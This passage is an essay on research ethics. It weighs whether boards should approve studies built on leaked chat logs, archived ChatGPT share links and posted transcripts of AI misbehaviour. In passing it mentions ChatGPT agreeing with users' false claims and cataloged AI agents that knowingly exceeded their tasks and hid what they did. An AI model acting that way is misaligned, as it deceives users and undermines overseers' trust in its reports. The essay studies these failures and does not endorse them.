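In the second case, security researchers find that a company has left an online storage folder of chat logs open to the public. The logs come from a service that passes questions to several AI models. The researchers tell the company, which closes the folder. A safety team then asks the researchers for their copy of the logs to measure how often each model gives harmful medical advice.

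The logs could provide a rate across all users of the service, which shared chats can't. The rate would be less useful for comparing models, because people may choose an expensive model for their hardest questions. The team could answer part of its question without the logs by sending medical questions from WildChat to current models. It needs the logs to learn how common such questions are in ordinary use and what happens later in the conversation.

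This proposal's main strength is the source of its data. The security researchers can say exactly where and when they found the files, and no thief has had a chance to alter them. However, the users haven't consented, and some may never have heard of the service because they reached it through another business.

The decision should depend on how much risk a study adds for the users. If only the security researchers copied the files, the chats became private again, apart from that copy, when the company closed the bucket. Any further copy would raise the users' risk from almost nothing. Although nobody broke into the bucket, copying these logs is in this respect harder to justify than copying a stolen database that is already on hacking forums, because refusing to copy them can keep the conversations private.

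The security researchers had a good reason to look at a few files, because they had to know what was exposed. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* describes a similar choice, which arose because scientists had left links to Google Docs in the files behind their papers. Two research teams opened a small sample to see whether anyone could access the documents, while a third opened none. The paper, which shares an author with one of the first two teams, defends opening the sample by arguing that criminals could open the same links and would warn nobody. That argument justifies checking and reporting an exposure, but not keeping the contents for a different study.

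The board should refuse to give the safety team a copy of the logs. It could approve the study if the company kept the logs and let the team run its software on the company's own systems, with an outside reviewer checking a sample. The company can't consent for its users, but this arrangement would create no new copy.

The company might refuse, especially if it feared the result, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about what should happen then. Some would let the security researchers run a single count on their copy before deleting it, because a careless company shouldn't be able to veto research into its own product. Others would insist on immediate deletion, because the security researchers kept the files only to prove that the bucket was open. The count is easier to accept if the security researchers still have the files for another good reason, such as a regulator's request to keep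 them.

### The archived share links

The third team wants to download shared ChatGPT conversations from the Internet Archive to study sycophancy. It would look for false claims by users and check whether ChatGPT became more likely to agree with those claims as a conversation went on.

These chats can't show how often ChatGPT is sycophantic, because users chose which ones to share. They could show how it gives in to users during a long conversation, and would supply realistic prompts for testing newer models. For short chats, the team should use WildChat or recruit volunteers. Long chats are scarce in datasets whose users agreed to publication, so the archive is a more unusual source of those.

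Unfortunately, long chats also identify people most easily, so restricting the study to them strengthens the case on uniqueness but weakens it on privacy. The team can reduce the privacy risk by analysing only a few hundred chats, publishing no text from them and reproducing any striking failure with invented prompts.

*Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* warns that research can make already public material easier to find. A stranger is unlikely to come across one particular chat among 100,000, but would find it at once if a paper listed its address. The team should therefore not publish any addresses. It should also drop every chat whose original link no longer opens, because the user may have deleted the chat.

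The board may reply that the study doesn't need its approval. This happened with *The Silent Spill* (2026), a study of sensitive information that leaks through web addresses in the Wayback Machine and other public collections. The researchers consulted their institution's ethics office, which decided that the study needed no formal review because the information was publicly accessible and the work did not involve human subjects. Even so, they kept the data on an encrypted disk that only one of them could physically reach, and used their own accounts to test how password-reset links behaved.

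A team with an exemption from review may think it has met the approval criterion, even though nobody has judged the study by the other five. Under Boustead and Herr's advice, a board should be very reluctant to treat long private chats as public. If the board still declines to review the study, the team should ask an outside panel to review it.

The board should approve the study for long chats whose links still open, provided the team can tell which users have deleted their chats. If OpenAI had disabled every old link, the team could not infer a user's wishes from a dead link and should use donated chats instead.

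A stricter reviewer might reject even the chats that are still online, since many people forget that they made a link. Fiesler and Proferes's survey of Twitter users gives this view some support. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* notes that the users were much less comfortable with researchers studying a person's whole history than a single tweet, and a long chat is closer to a history. A more lenient reviewer could answer that this study is about ChatGPT's replies, not the user.

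### The posted transcripts

The fourth team wants to collect transcripts that people posted on social media to show an AI misbehaving, and search them for deception. Shaffer Shane and colleagues did this with posts on X. They argued that users had shared the posts publicly to raise concern about what an AI did, and had in effect submitted them for peer review. They removed usernames before examining the posts and used only AI models that do not keep inputs for training.

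Their argument about consent is convincing for most of the 698 incidents they identified. Someone who posts a screenshot and complains that an AI agent lied wants people to look at it. The argument is weaker for the millions of posts that their first, broad search collected, which would have included jokes and unrelated complaints, though the intrusion was small because software quickly discarded most of them. It is also weaker when a post shows a colleague's email or someone else's transcript.

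This team could also reply to the post and ask for permission to describe the incident. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest contacting people to check whether an incident is authentic, and the same message could include this request. Nobody could do this for millions of posts, but a team could easily do it for the 20 or 30 cases it discusses in detail.

Whether the team needs the posts depends on what it wants to show. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which an AI agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent knowingly exceeded its task and tried to hide what it had done. Those cases are enough to show that deception happens in real use. A larger collection of posts is more useful for finding new kinds of deception or noticing a sudden increase.

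Screenshots are easy to fake. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told their AI model to give low scores to memes, promotions and implausible stories, then tested it on 52 posts that two experts had also scored. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between the model and the experts' joint score. This comparison favours the model, because a joint score is usually an average, which is easier to match than one person's judgement. Nor does agreement establish that the posts were genuine, since a good forgery could fool both the experts and the model.

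The board should approve this study after a short review. The risk is low, the users wanted attention for the failure, and the team can ask them about the cases it features. Shaffer Shane and colleagues don't mention an ethics board in their section on privacy and ethics. They removed usernames before examining the posts, but then published a table of examples with links to the originals, where anyone can see who wrote them. Even in a short review, a board could have questioned those links.

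Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether a study should link to the posts where people reported problems. The links let readers check the evidence, credit the person who reported the problem, and stop working if that person deletes the post. But they also bring new readers to posts in which people may have described an expensive mistake at work. Asking the person for permission before linking would settle most cases.

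The verdict would change if the transcripts came from a closed group, such as an online support group for people harmed by a chatbot. Its members would be reporting the same kinds of failure, but only to each other, so the team would need permission from the group and from each person whose transcript it wanted to use.
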